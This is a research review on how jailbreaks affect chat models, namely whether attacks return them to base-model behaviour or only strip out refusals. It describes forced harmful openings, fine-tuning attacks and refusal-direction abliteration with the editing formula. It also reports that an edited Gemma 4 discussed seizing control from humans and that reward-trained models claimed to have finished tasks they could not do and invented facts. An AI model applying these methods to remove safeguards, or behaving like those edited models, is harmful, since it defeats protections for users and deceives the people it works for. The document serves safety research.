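The pattern matches how these models refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of the requests, and the Gemma chat model with "I am unable" on 96.7 per cent. The base models can finish a refusal once it has started. Beginning their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful outputs from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin its responses with a refusal.

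Forced openings can also push a chat model towards harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1 per cent of cases after the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 56.1 per cent after 20, and only 57.0 per cent after 40. If the chat model was behaving like its base model by then, the base model would also abandon about four in ten harmful answers after the same openings, which is possible but would be surprising.

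The first few tokens of an answer also matter in attacks that change the model's weights. A few steps of training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful output from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens, training on harmful examples left the rate at 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the penalty. But they measured these changes from the original chat model, so the result doesn't show whether the model moved towards the base model.

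### Why an answer continues as it began

Wei and colleagues traced the success of forced openings to a tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue an answer as it began. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability the base model gave to each next token in those responses. For both kinds of response, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off.

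This confidence also helps explain why safety training leaves the model's predictions of later tokens mostly unchanged. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. With the standard loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. For example, if the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.98, the gradient has size 0.95 at the first word and only 0.02 at the later one.

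Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version for supervised fine-tuning and for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5. At that level, the push is still about half its maximum. The tendency is therefore real, but training would affect the rest of the answer more than the theorem implies.

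Qi and colleagues give a simpler explanation based on the training data. People who write example answers don't write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reward training, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost never one to penalise. Forcing the model to start with a harmful opening therefore puts it in a situation that safety training barely covered.

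This is probably the best case for the reversion account, in a modified form. The jailbreak moves the model to a part of the answer where its probabilities were already close to the base model's, without undoing any training.

### How much difference remains

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured the divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI. It fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 late in it, so the two models became closer but still differed.

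Even small divergences at late tokens, such as 0.5, add up over a long answer. The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over answers that the first model writes. If the divergence stayed at 0.5 for 200 later tokens of the chat model's own writing, those tokens would contribute 100, compared with 1.8 from the first token.

Some of the remaining difference is stylistic. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, and the most frequent were punctuation, formatting and common words. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so the version mismatch may explain part of the difference.

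Some of the difference that remains between the chat and base models after a forced opening also seems to be refusal. In another experiment, Bach and colleagues exaggerated the changes from post-training by lowering the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap. The success rate of forced openings against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. The method would have had no effect if the two models had been identical after the opening.

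The intervention was strong, though, pushing the divergence to between 6 and 10, far above its normal level. Most benchmark scores moved by less than two points, but many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which wouldn't reveal garbled prose. So the experiment is good evidence that a trace of safety training persists late in the answer, but much weaker evidence that the trace normally affects what the model writes.

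### Testing the inference to reversion

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, put the reversion reading plainly, writing that after a compliant opening "the aligned distribution collapses back to the base model's". A small invented example shows what is right about this and what isn't. Suppose an answer can begin only with "I" or "Sure", and the models have these probabilities:

| | Chat model | Base model |
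|---|---|---|
| Begins with "I" | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Begins with "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Harmful answer, given "I" | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer, given "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful answer overall | 0.009 | 0.72 |

Suppose also that the two models give identical probabilities to every token after the first. The divergence on the first token is then

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.54 nats

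and it is zero at every later position. Left to write their own answers, the models behave very differently, and the base model produces harmful ones 80 times as often. If an attacker forces both to begin with "Sure", each produces a harmful answer 90 per cent of the time and nobody could tell them apart.

Forcing the chat model to begin with "Sure" doesn't change the model. It would continue the same way in the 1 per cent of cases where it produces "Sure" without the attack. The attack also doesn't restore the base model's 80 per cent probability of beginning with "Sure". Without a forced opening, the chat model would still refuse the next request 99 per cent of the time.

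The example assumes that the models agree after the first token. In the real measurements, they might agree because the base model is imitating an assistant, rather than because the chat model has stopped being one. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the harmful answers, and although it was jailbroken, it was still a chat model, so its answers presumably look like an assistant's. A base model given 40 tokens of an orderly answer should predict more of the same. The refusal experiment is a clear example of such imitation, because a base Llama model that begins with an apology goes on to refuse much as the chat model does, even though it is still a base model.

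The measurement also doesn't show that the chat model would write such an answer unaided. Both models were reading text they hadn't written, and if they wrote their own answers, a small difference between the models at any position could make those answers diverge. The test covered only harmful requests, so a jailbroken model could match its base model on the rest of a harmful answer and still summarise a news article like any assistant.

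A better test would give both models the same compliant opening and then let each write freely. Base models have habits such as continuing past the end of an answer into another question. If the jailbroken chat model did this about as often as its base model, that would support the reversion account. If it finished the answer and stopped, subtraction would be the better description. The per-position measurements can't distinguish the two accounts, because chat and base models already agree on most tokens of an ordinary answer.

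### Training that reaches past the opening

Safety training can change more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on data that included 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. Afterward, the model diverged more from its base model even at tokens well into a harmful answer, and forcing it to start with a harmful opening mostly stopped working as a jailbreak.

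| Harmful tokens supplied | Original chat model: harmful output (%) | After the extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The model's ordinary answers became slightly less helpful. On a general test, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. It remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

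*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a related measure, the difference between the log-probabilities that an unaligned and an aligned model give to each token of an unsafe answer. Over positions 20 to 100, the average difference was 3.3 with a baseline training method and 9.0 with a new one. A difference of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely under the aligned model, so even the baseline method had a considerable effect deep into the answer. The depth of safety training evidently depends on the method, and results from Llama 2 may not carry over to later models.

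Two studies from late 2026 report changes spread over a longer stretch of the output. Ma and colleagues trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. They compared each trained model with the same model given the same instructions but without this training. The two diverged across the positions where the assessment would normally fall, and the divergence peaked near the decision and then faded.

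Those positions need careful interpretation because Ma and colleagues measured every model on one fixed text, the original model's direct reply, which contained no assessment or decision. Their interventions are more convincing. When they forced the written decision to be "comply", the untrained versions became much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer. When they instead forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its safety only gradually, but training helped the Qwen model much less. So the training affected the reply itself, at least in Llama, and not just the written decision.

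*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to identify harmful intent as they reason. The same per-position divergence, averaged over many responses, stayed high throughout on safety data and low on general data. Unlike in the shallow pattern, the training changed how the models handle harmful requests from beginning to end, but it had little effect on other text.

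The best argument for the reversion account doesn't apply to models like these. It assumes that safety training barely changes the later part of an answer, so forcing the opening makes the model behave like its base model again. If training has changed the whole response, getting past the first few tokens isn't enough to do that. An attack could still succeed, but its success would need another explanation.

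However, neither study measured distance from a pretrained model. The "base" models in *SHALLOWDEFEND* are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both finished chat models, and those in *SAVeR²* are DeepSeek reasoning models before their extra safety training. An attack that undid all the new training would restore an assistant that refuses less often, as the subtraction account predicts. The low divergence on general data also fits subtraction, because it suggests developers can add safety behaviour, and perhaps attackers can remove it, without changing much else.

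### Does a compliant chat model keep its narrow range?

Measuring the variety of models' answers avoids the problem of supplied text, because the models write those answers themselves. Variety should return under reversion but not under subtraction.

The closest evidence comes from harmless tasks. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through each stage of post-training. They collected 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The finished instruction-following model kept 34 per cent of the base model's variety, and the finished reasoning model kept 38 per cent. Versions that had only reward training, not training on example answers or preference pairs, kept 93 per cent on average.

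Karouzos and colleagues then made the reasoning models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the response, which is a harmless kind of forced opening. Accuracy fell on many tasks, by as much as 32 per cent in geometry, but variety barely changed. The largest exception was a slight rise in story writing. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and doesn't depend on the format of the response. This suggests that a drop in ability after a jailbreak shouldn't be treated as a sign of reversion, because here the models got worse without recovering the base model's range.

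The jump in variety that Yang and colleagues produced by filling the context with random tokens supports the same conclusion. It faded as the models kept writing, and the chat models generally stayed in a lower range than their base models throughout.

Neither group sampled answers from jailbroken models, but both results suggest that a jailbreak using a prompt or a forced opening, which leaves the weights unchanged, would produce harmful answers about as uniform as a chat model's harmless ones. An attack that retrains the model might produce more varied answers, since training narrowed the chat model's answers.

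An experiment on harmful requests would need a carefully chosen measure. The Olmo reasoning model's stories scored higher than the base model's on variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Judged by wording alone, post-training would seem to have made the stories more varied. The task matters too. On science questions with worked examples, Yang and colleagues measured an average of 1.31 plausible next tokens for the base model Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its chat version. That gap is too small to show which of the two a jailbroken model resembles, so open-ended requests would be more useful.

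## Removing the refusal direction from a chat model

Abliteration edits a chat model's weights to suppress its refusal direction, without further training or examples of harmful answers. Such a narrow edit seems unlikely to turn a chat model back into its base model. Measurements show that many base models refuse harmful requests more often than an abliterated chat model does, which makes reversion seem even less likely.

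### Finding and removing the direction

A language model keeps each token's activations in a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A direction is a pattern across those numbers, and an activation can contain a lot of it or none.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the pattern that makes a chat model refuse. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just before the answer begins, and subtracted one average from the other:

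r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Each layer and token position gives a different r. The researchers kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed, provided that it also caused refusals when added and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. To make a model refuse, they added r to the activations at one layer. To stop it refusing, they removed the part of every activation x that lies along r, at every layer:

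x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂ · x is the component of x along that direction. If activations had only two numbers and r̂ were (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The original form of abliteration makes the equivalent subtraction in every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which has exactly the same effect and is permanent.

Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before the edit and 1 after it. Adding the direction increased refusals, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

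The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger. Later work finds several such directions in some models.

### Base models refuse too

Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests, but in an appendix they checked whether the refusal direction exists before post-training. They took the direction from four chat models and measured how closely the activations of the corresponding base models lined up with it. These activations lined up closely on harmful requests and much less on harmless ones, almost as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that post-training repurposes a representation the base model already has. On its own, this result shows only that base models represent harmful and harmless requests differently, which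 is useful for predicting text whether or not a refusal follows.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested the assumption by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests and the chat models 90 per cent. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. The count included only responses that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so it probably missed some of the base models' refusals.

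However, the base models received each request in a template with one turn for a user and another for an assistant. Qwen's base model had no trouble with its chat version's template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the template. The 48 per cent refusal rate is therefore for base models prompted to write an assistant's reply.

Kissane and colleagues then extracted refusal directions from the base and chat models and applied them to the base models. Adding a direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88 per cent and also made them refuse harmless requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals. In these two families, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

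LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model refused about half the harmful requests. Those refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own refusal direction often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal". Removing a refusal direction didn't stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction worked, but removing the base model's did not. Post-training may have built a largely new refusal mechanism in Vicuna. But LLaMA 1 is a weak model that sometimes repeated the instruction, which could explain some of the odd results.

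### Where a base model's refusals come from

ChatGPT is an obvious possible source of these refusals, because Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came after its release. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues also questioned whether these two were base models in the usual sense. Alibaba trained the next Qwen generation partly on instruction data and on text written by Qwen 1.5 models, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could make the model more likely to continue a harmful request with a refusal.

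Neither explanation works well for LLaMA 1, because Meta collected its web text before November 2022. One commenter who had blamed filtering withdrew that argument for this reason, but still thought filtering and ChatGPT text might explain why newer base models refuse so fluently.

A follow-up test in the same discussion suggests that a base model's refusals depend on the prompt. Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began with Vicuna's introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Another commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful instructions, and that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". On this view, the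 base model refuses because the prompt gives it the role of a character who would refuse.

Later studies confirm that base models refuse, but at widely varying rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used requests from the BeaverTails dataset. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested both base and chat models on 200 requests from GuidedBench. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 100 requests from AdvBench.

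| Model family | Source of requests | Base model refuses (%) | Chat model refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | BeaverTails | 15.6 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 21 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 8B | GuidedBench | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 35.2 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GuidedBench | 47.5 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 48.0 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 9B | GuidedBench | 97.5 | 100 |

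The base version of Llama 3.1 8B appears twice, at 21 and 47.5 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on which requests are used and how the results are counted.

The figure for Qwen3.5 suggests that some recent base models have learned to refuse almost as reliably as chat models. Some researchers now teach this on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant explains why it won't help, and includes these dialogues in the pretraining data. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular safety reflections to pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9 per cent to between 1.0 and 2.9 per cent, before any fine-tuning. If developers adopt such methods, a jailbreak that restored the base model would produce a model that still refuses.

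### Carrying a direction from base to chat

If post-training only strengthened an existing mechanism, the base model's refusal direction should also work in the chat model. Du and colleagues tested this by extracting a refusal direction from each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version trained only on example answers, and the finished chat model. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The base model's refusal direction had very low similarity to the other two, but a direction that separates true statements from false ones was much the same in all three models.

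The next table shows the finished chat model's refusal rate after each intervention. With no intervention, the model refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model itself | 1 | 100 |
| The version trained only on example answers | 36 | 98 |
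| The base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the finished chat model. It had more effect in the version trained only on example answers, where adding it made the model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. So the refusal mechanism seems to have become less like the base model's as post-training went on.

Du and colleagues found the same limited transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which belong to the two families in which Kissane and colleagues had found a shared mechanism. The results are compatible because Kissane and colleagues tested the chat model's refusal direction in the base model, where it worked, while Du and colleagues tested the base model's direction in the chat model, where it mostly didn't.

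The way researchers compute the direction may explain the asymmetry. They take the difference between an average over harmful requests and an average over harmless ones, which captures everything that distinguishes the two groups, including topics and vocabulary. Refusal is a large part of that difference in a chat model, which refuses nearly all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. In a base model that refuses a fifth of harmful requests, other differences could easily be larger. Even in the base Llama model, removing its own direction lowered refusals only from 21 to 17 per cent.

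A poor estimate of the direction would fail in the chat model even if the mechanism were the same. For example, if its cosine similarity to the chat model's direction were 0.1, removing it would leave more than 99 per cent of the chat direction's strength. These directions don't transfer, as Du and colleagues say, but that is weaker evidence that post-training replaced the mechanism.

### Fewer refusals than the base model

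The same experiment allows a direct test of reversion, because Du and colleagues gave harmful requests to the base model, the chat model and an abliterated version of the chat model. The base model refused 21 per cent, the chat model 98 per cent and the abliterated one 1 per cent. An edit that only undid post-training should have stopped at about 21 per cent. (Du and colleagues removed the direction while the model was running, which is equivalent to editing the weights.)

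The results from Kissane and colleagues help explain why removing the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse less often than its base model. In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's refusal direction also controls refusals in the base model, so removing it eliminates any refusals that came from pretraining as well as those added by post-training. If a base model refuses about half of all harmful requests, a chat model that never refuses isn't behaving like its base model.

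A base model with its own refusals removed would be a closer pretrained counterpart. Yu and colleagues made such models by searching for a small set of components, less than 1 per cent of the total, that produces refusals on its own and whose removal leads to compliance. Switching off these components in three base models cut refusals to below 1 per cent. On another set of requests, HarmBench, harmful compliance rose from 33–48 per cent to 88–91 per cent. Switching off the same number of random components had much less effect.

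The search rewarded compliance, and separate runs found sets that overlapped by only 26 per cent, so there is probably no single refusal circuit in a base model. But the experiment shows that refusals suppressed a good deal of compliance even before post-training.

This argument is much weaker for a model like Pythia 12B, whose refusal rate can be 13 or 100 per cent depending on the prompt. It also concerns only refusals. An abliterated model could refuse less than its base model and still have become more like it in other ways, so the comparison should also include harmless requests.

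### What the edit leaves in place

Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmless requests almost exactly as before once its refusal direction was removed. When asked for five foods native to Mexico, both versions began with the same sentence and listed avocados, chillies and cactus in the same order, with the same descriptions. Benchmark scores mostly changed little. The edited model could also still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the edit hadn't simply blocked those words.

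The edited model also still described itself as an assistant that refuses some requests. When the researchers listed five requests and asked which it would reject, it chose the same three as the original model, but its reasons no longer made sense. It said it would reject a request about making a petrol bomb because the question was factual rather than creative. This is only one example, but it is what one would expect if the edit had removed refusal and slightly impaired the model. A model that had become a different character, or gone back to being a base model, would be less likely to repeat the assistant's old rules.

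Some abliterated models also still followed written safety instructions. Llama 2 chat models come with a default system prompt, text placed before the conversation, that includes instructions to avoid harmful content. Abliterated Llama-2-70B-Chat gave harmful answers to 62.9 per cent of HarmBench requests without this prompt and 4.4 per cent with it. The same prompt had hardly any effect on abliterated Qwen models.

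Next-token distributions allow a more precise comparison. On harmless requests, the KL divergence between the original and edited models at the first token of the answer ranged from 0.014 to 0.092 nats across the 13 models. Arditi and colleagues capped this range by rejecting any direction that scored above 0.1, but they found a direction within that limit that controlled refusal in every model.

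Other edits are less precise. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) used an automated abliteration tool on eight chat models and measured first-token divergences of 0.043 to 1.646 on 100 harmless prompts. At the top of that range, the edit clearly changed more than refusals.

The first token of an answer may also be unrepresentative, so *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared whole answers. For each of 42 abliterated models, Young took the original model's answers to 350 benign prompts and calculated how much less probable each token was under the edited model. The average difference ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token across the models. At 0.279, the original model typically gives each token about 1.3 times the probability that the edited model does. Some of this difference comes from refusals, because the original models wrongly refused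 some of the benign prompts and nearly all the edited models did so less often.

As a rough comparison, Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 nats between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B at the start of an answer and 0.5 later on, but they used harmful requests and a different calculation. Neither Arditi and colleagues nor Young compared the abliterated models with their base models, so the divergences they measured can't show whether the edit moved a model towards its base or somewhere else.

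A model's predictions of web text offer an indirect check on whether the edit restores the base model. Post-training often makes these predictions worse, so restoring the base model should improve them. Arditi and colleagues measured the average loss per token on The Pile, a collection of mostly web text, before and after the edit. The loss changed by less than 0.03 nats in all 13 models, rising in seven and falling in six.

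Gemma 7B is the most informative case. Its chat version predicted this text very badly, with a loss of 5.98 when the other models were between 1.9 and 3.5, so a return to the base model should have lowered the loss a great deal. Removing the refusal direction only lowered it to 5.96. The pretrained Gemma wasn't tested on the same text, so the size of the expected improvement is a guess.

### Two versions of Gemma 4 in conversation

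Short answers could hide differences that build up over a long conversation. In 2026, a researcher compared the 31-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 4 with a public copy edited to remove its refusals. The edit used arbitrary-rank ablation, which doesn't first find a refusal direction but adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless ones. In each conversation, two instances of the same version talked to each other for up to 50 turns, starting from a short opening message.

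When that message simply invited them to do as they liked, both versions tended to end up in the same loop of blissful farewells. The researcher then trained simple classifiers to identify which version had written a transcript, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Classifiers that used message lengths and how often a conversation got stuck repeating itself were 55 per cent accurate. Those that used word choice reached 80 per cent, and those that used a neural network's numerical summary of the text reached 81 per cent.

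An accuracy of 80 per cent is compatible with a small change, because small clues add up over a long transcript. If the models differed by only 0.05 nats per token, someone who could see both models' probabilities could almost always tell from 1,000 tokens which model wrote them.

The transcripts became easier to tell apart when the opening message suggested harm. When explicitly invited to scheme and deceive, the original model soon raised safety concerns, while the edited one discussed how to take control of the world from humans. This fits subtraction, which predicts that the two versions will differ most where the original would object. The researcher also had the informal impression that the edited model had kept a similar persona.

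But even the neutral conversations differed somewhat, and the experiment can't show whether the missing refusals or side effects of the edit caused this. Comparing the original model with a copy that had an equally large edit but still refused would help separate these causes. The experiment also didn't test the pretrained Gemma 4, so it can't show whether the edit made the chat model's conversations any more like the base model's.

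## Three ways of making a chat model comply, compared

Abliteration leaves most of a chat model's behaviour intact, but other attacks on the weights may not. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to make each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comply with harmful requests, then ran the same tests on the resulting models.

The three methods were abliteration, training on examples, and training by reward. In training on examples, the model learns to copy ready-made harmful answers. In training by reward, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores how badly each one violates a safety policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both kinds of training used the same small set of harmful requests.

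In this paper, "base model" means the finished chat model before the attack. Kabir and Tiganj did not test the pretrained version of either model. When they call reward training the most "base-like" method, they mean that it changes the assistant least. This finding supports the subtraction account but is not direct evidence for or against reversion.

### How compliant the models became

GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests from 1 to 5, and all three methods brought both models close to 5. Even when reward training covered only one category of harm, such as deception, the resulting models averaged about 4.6 across 16 categories, although the one trained on privacy violations generalised less.

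Kabir and Tiganj found a clearer difference between the methods in another test, which used a different pool of requests. They counted how often a model complied and how often its answer also passed a validity check. Llama complied with 80.7 per cent of requests after reward training and 77.6 per cent after abliteration, but only 46.0 per cent after training on examples. Its answers were both compliant and valid for 66.4, 60.0 and 30.9 per cent of requests respectively. The three versions of Qwen were much closer together, at 54 to 56 per cent. The example-trained Llama was therefore less capable of helping with these requests than its near-perfect harmfulness score suggests.

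### Abilities, bias and personality

The models differed far more on harmless tasks. All figures in this table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and test | Chat model | Reward | Abliteration | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, following exact instructions (IFEval) | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 65.7 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
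| Qwen, truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 62.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 45.9 |
| Qwen, social bias (BBQ) | 77.2 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama, following exact instructions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama, choosing how a passage continues | 71.7 | 65.4 | 72.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama, social bias | 64.1 | 49.1 | 62.1 | 38.0 |

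Llama lost nearly all of its mathematical ability after training on examples, and its score on a programming test fell from 68.3 to 0.0. Reward training and abliteration left both models' mathematics scores within a point of the originals.

Reward training still lowered Llama's scores by 10 points on truthfulness and 15 on social bias, and abliteration lowered Qwen's score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, from 83.4 to 68.4. If the methods had removed only the models' refusals, these scores shouldn't have changed.

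Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models personality questionnaires covering the "Big Five" traits and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Training on examples shifted the answers most. Reward-trained Qwen's Big Five answers changed little, but its dark triad answers changed more, and reward-trained Llama's dark triad answers also shifted noticeably. These shifts could be a sign of a new character, as the persona account predicts. But a model rewarded for violating a policy might agree with an unpleasant statement for the same reason it agrees to an unpleasant request, and a model that has largely stopped following instructions may not answer a questionnaire meaningfully. Kabir and Tiganj treat the scores only as descriptions of behaviour.

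### Recognising harm while complying

In the self-audit test, Kabir and Tiganj showed each model a harmful request, told it not to answer, and asked it to choose a label for how far the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. Reward-trained models gave about the same ratings as the original chat models. They rated requests as ones an assistant should refuse, even though they would carry out the same requests when asked directly. Abliterated Llama's ratings also stayed near the top of the scale, while abliterated Qwen's fell somewhat. Both models' ratings fell sharply when the models were trained on examples.

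Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the example-trained models had lost their internal understanding of harm. However, the test requires a model to read a list of options and reply with only a label, and these models' scores for following exact instructions had fallen by more than half. Some of the collapse on the test could come from failing to follow its instructions.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's activations instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, and reports that training models to accept harmful instructions barely affected their internal judgement of harm. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that one kind of training attack shifted activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction, which would leave that judgement unchanged. The example-trained Llama was so badly damaged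 that it may be an exception, but its self-audit can't establish that.

Kabir and Tiganj then asked the models to consider, before answering, whether a request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. Average harmfulness on one set of requests changed as follows:

| Model | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reward | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, examples | 4.8 | 4.1 |
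| Llama, reward | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Llama, examples | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The prompt lowered reward-trained Qwen's score from the highest possible to the lowest. The attack therefore seems to have changed only what the model does by default, without removing its ability to refuse.

Kabir and Tiganj call the effect on example-trained models "negligible", which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, whose score fell slightly more than the reward-trained version's. We can't tell why from the score, because refusals and useless answers both count as harmless, and a longer prompt might have made a damaged model write worse text. Counting refusals separately would settle this.

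### Agreeing to the impossible

After reward training, the models began claiming to have completed tasks they had no means of doing, a side effect that the ordinary ability tests missed. Kabir and Tiganj measured a related failure by asking about things that don't exist and counting how often each model made up information instead of saying they didn't exist. The original Llama did this 16.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.0 per cent after reward training, 98.3 per cent after training on examples, and only 12.5 per cent after abliteration. Qwen's rate rose from 60.8 to 98.8 per cent with reward training.

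Subtraction, taken strictly, doesn't predict this, because refusing to help with a crime and admitting that an animal is invented are different acts, and reward training suppressed both. One could broaden subtraction to cover every kind of "no", or describe the result as a new character who agrees to everything.

Further training can also separate admitting limits from refusing harmful requests again. When Kabir and Tiganj gave the reward-trained models a little more training that rewarded them for admitting their limits, Llama's rate of made-up answers fell to 2.0 per cent and Qwen's to 78.8. Harmful compliance fell only slightly, from 80.7 to 75.6 per cent in Llama and from 74.4 to 73.6 in Qwen.

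### Comparing activations without the pretrained model

Kabir and Tiganj also compared activations, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The method runs the same prompts through two models and puts each model's activations at a given layer into a matrix, X or Y, with one row per prompt and the average of every column set to zero. Then:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern, even if one is rotated, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. A second measure, which compares the distances between pairs of prompts, gave the same ordering.

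On harmful prompts, the reward-trained models stayed closest to the original chat models, and the example-trained models in both families moved furthest from them. Abliterated Qwen resembled reward-trained Qwen except in the deeper layers, while abliterated Llama diverged from the original chat model much earlier in the network. The reward-trained models changed mainly in their later layers, but this pattern isn't specific to jailbreaking. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in later layers for every model and task it examined.

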